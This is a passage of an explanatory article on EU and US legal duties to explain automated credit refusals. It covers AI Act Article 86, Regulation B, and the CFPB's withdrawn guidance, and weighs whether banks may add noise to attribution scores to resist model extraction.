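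The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right in Article 86. People harmed by a significant decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation using it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right covers decisions that a person helped make, whereas the GDPR right concerns fully automated ones. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, although a formula with four weights may be too simple to qualify as an AI system.

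Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but applicants can't use it yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk were postponed and won't apply until 2 December 2027, but the date of Article 86 didn't change. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the original proposal, explains that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then.

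Even then, the Act will cover a credit system already in service only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that keeps its old model could avoid Article 86 for years. It would still have to comply with the GDPR and the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. Article 18(8) of the directive, which Lawplayer reproduces, gives consumers a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

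### Principal reasons in the United States

American law is more specific about the content of a refusal letter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), interprets this duty in its official *Comment for 1002.9*. Under that interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. Lenders need not give a fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

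The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The same interpretation gives lenders two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the main reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

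For a linear model, the second method gives the same attribution scores as in the earlier examples, with the average applicant as the reference input. If an applicant's four features are 2, 2, 2 and 3 units below average, the shortfalls are 4 points for income, 2 for savings, 1 for years in job and 0 for years at address, so the SHAP scores are −4, −2, −1 and 0. The first method amounts to using a typical applicant who barely passed as the reference input instead.

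A lender may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar". Whether noisy scores qualify depends on how the bank uses them:

- If the letter names all three factors with negative scores, log-normal noise never changes the list. Gaussian noise occasionally reverses a sign and so removes a reason.
- If the letter names only two factors, the exact scores select income and savings. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian noise drops at least one of them from about 24% of letters, usually in favour of years in job.

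The bank can truthfully name years in job, which did count against this applicant, but it breaks the rule by leaving out income or savings. Giving a reason that is nearly right doesn't help much either. In its instructions for the sample refusal forms, the CFPB tells lenders that consider only references from banks to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB's interpretation doesn't require lenders to list the reasons in order of importance. But a lender that relies on a credit score may also have to disclose the key factors behind that score under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires them to be listed in order of importance. Noise that swaps the first two factors would make that list wrong, even if both remain on it.

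### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once gave lenders more direct guidance on complex models. Circular 2022-03 covered refusals based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary of the guidance, a lender can't excuse a failure to give reasons by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms.

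The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025), covered 67 documents and didn't dispute the content of any of them. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

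The withdrawal doesn't change what a refusal letter must contain, because the Act and Regulation B set those requirements. The rules on accuracy and on omitted reasons are in the official interpretation, which remains in place. The withdrawn warning was written with complex models in mind, but a lender that uses a neural network and multiplies its attribution scores by random factors is still not exempt from these requirements.

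### Keeping the order and hiding the sizes

The simplest way the bank could try to keep the noise without giving wrong reasons is to redraw the random factors until the released scores are in the right order. For the four credit features at σ = 0.5, the first draw succeeds 62% of the time, so the bank needs about 1.6 draws per letter on average. Discarding draws also shifts the average scores. For example, if income and savings have scores with true sizes of 4 and 2, and the bank only requires income to rank above savings, the released scores average about 4.6 and 1.9. An attacker who knows the procedure can correct for this shift.

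American law doesn't require attribution scores, so the bank could list the exact reasons in order and leave the scores out. This is simpler than adding noise, and the explanation stays accurate. It protects the model less than one might expect, because an attacker can choose applications that reveal where the order changes.

Suppose the attacker knows the averages and always enters an income 2 units below average, which scores −4. Savings have half the weight of income, so they become the main reason only when they are more than 4 units below average. The attacker searches for this threshold between 0 and 10 units, halving the range with each application. After five applications, the range is about 0.3 units wide, and its midpoint gives the ratio of the two weights to within about 4%. Each letter ranks all the features, so the attacker can search for the weight of years in job at the same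 time. The attacker therefore needs only five letters to estimate the relative weights of the whole model, compared with about 100 noisy explanations at σ = 0.5 for similar accuracy.

Noise would disrupt this search only by changing the order of the reasons, but those changes also make a letter legally risky. Where the law allows it, the bank can do better by listing the principal reasons in no particular order, so that the attacker learns which factors are on the list but not which comes first. If there are more features than places on the list, the attacker can still find the point at which one factor replaces another.

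In the EU, a bare list may not be enough. It shows applicants which data counted, but not how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the Court suggested giving. The applicant with scores of −4, −2 and −1 is 7 points short, and would need 3.5 more units of income, 7 more of savings or 14 more of time in the job to be approved. An applicant given all three exact figures can immediately work out the relative weights, since each figure is 7 divided by a weight.

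Noise is a poor way to hide these figures, since about half of the noisy income figures would be too low. The bank could instead round up and write that 4 more units of income would have been enough. This statement would be true and hide the exact figure, and the applicant could safely act on it. Giving only one such figure per letter would reveal even less.

### Telling applicants about the noise

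Some lenders might prefer to publish noisy scores and disclose the noise, for example by stating that the order of the reasons is exact but the size of each is typically off by 30%. This disclosure does little to weaken security, because an attacker can estimate the noise level from repeated answers anyway and the lender can keep the individual random factors secret.

Disclosing that the sizes are approximate makes them much less misleading, but disclosure can't correct a wrong list of reasons. If every letter stated that its main reason is wrong one time in five, some letters would still omit a principal reason, and applicants wouldn't know whether theirs did.

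The lender's other argument for noise is that applicants will game the model. Someone who learns how much savings count could borrow money from a relative just before applying and repay it afterwards. The Court of Justice discussed trade secrets and other people's data, but not gaming. Noise would also do little to prevent gaming, because a truthful letter still has to name savings if they were a principal reason. The noise hides only how much the applicant would need to borrow.

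Noise can harm applicants more than it helps lenders. If the bank has recorded someone's income incorrectly, a letter that names income first prompts them to check that entry. If noise puts savings first, they may check their savings, find no error and give up. Someone planning to apply again could try to improve the wrong part of their finances. A bank that insists on noise should at least keep the exact scores for the employee who reviews a complaint, and for any authority or court that asks for them.

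No court or regulator appears to have ruled on reasons that a lender has deliberately perturbed. Neither the Court of Justice in CK's case nor the CFPB in its interpretation discusses added noise, and no ruling can be made under Article 86 while no system counts as high-risk. Until a court or regulator rules on this, a lender is in a stronger legal position if it gives true reasons with few or no numbers than if it gives precise-looking numbers that it knows to be wrong.
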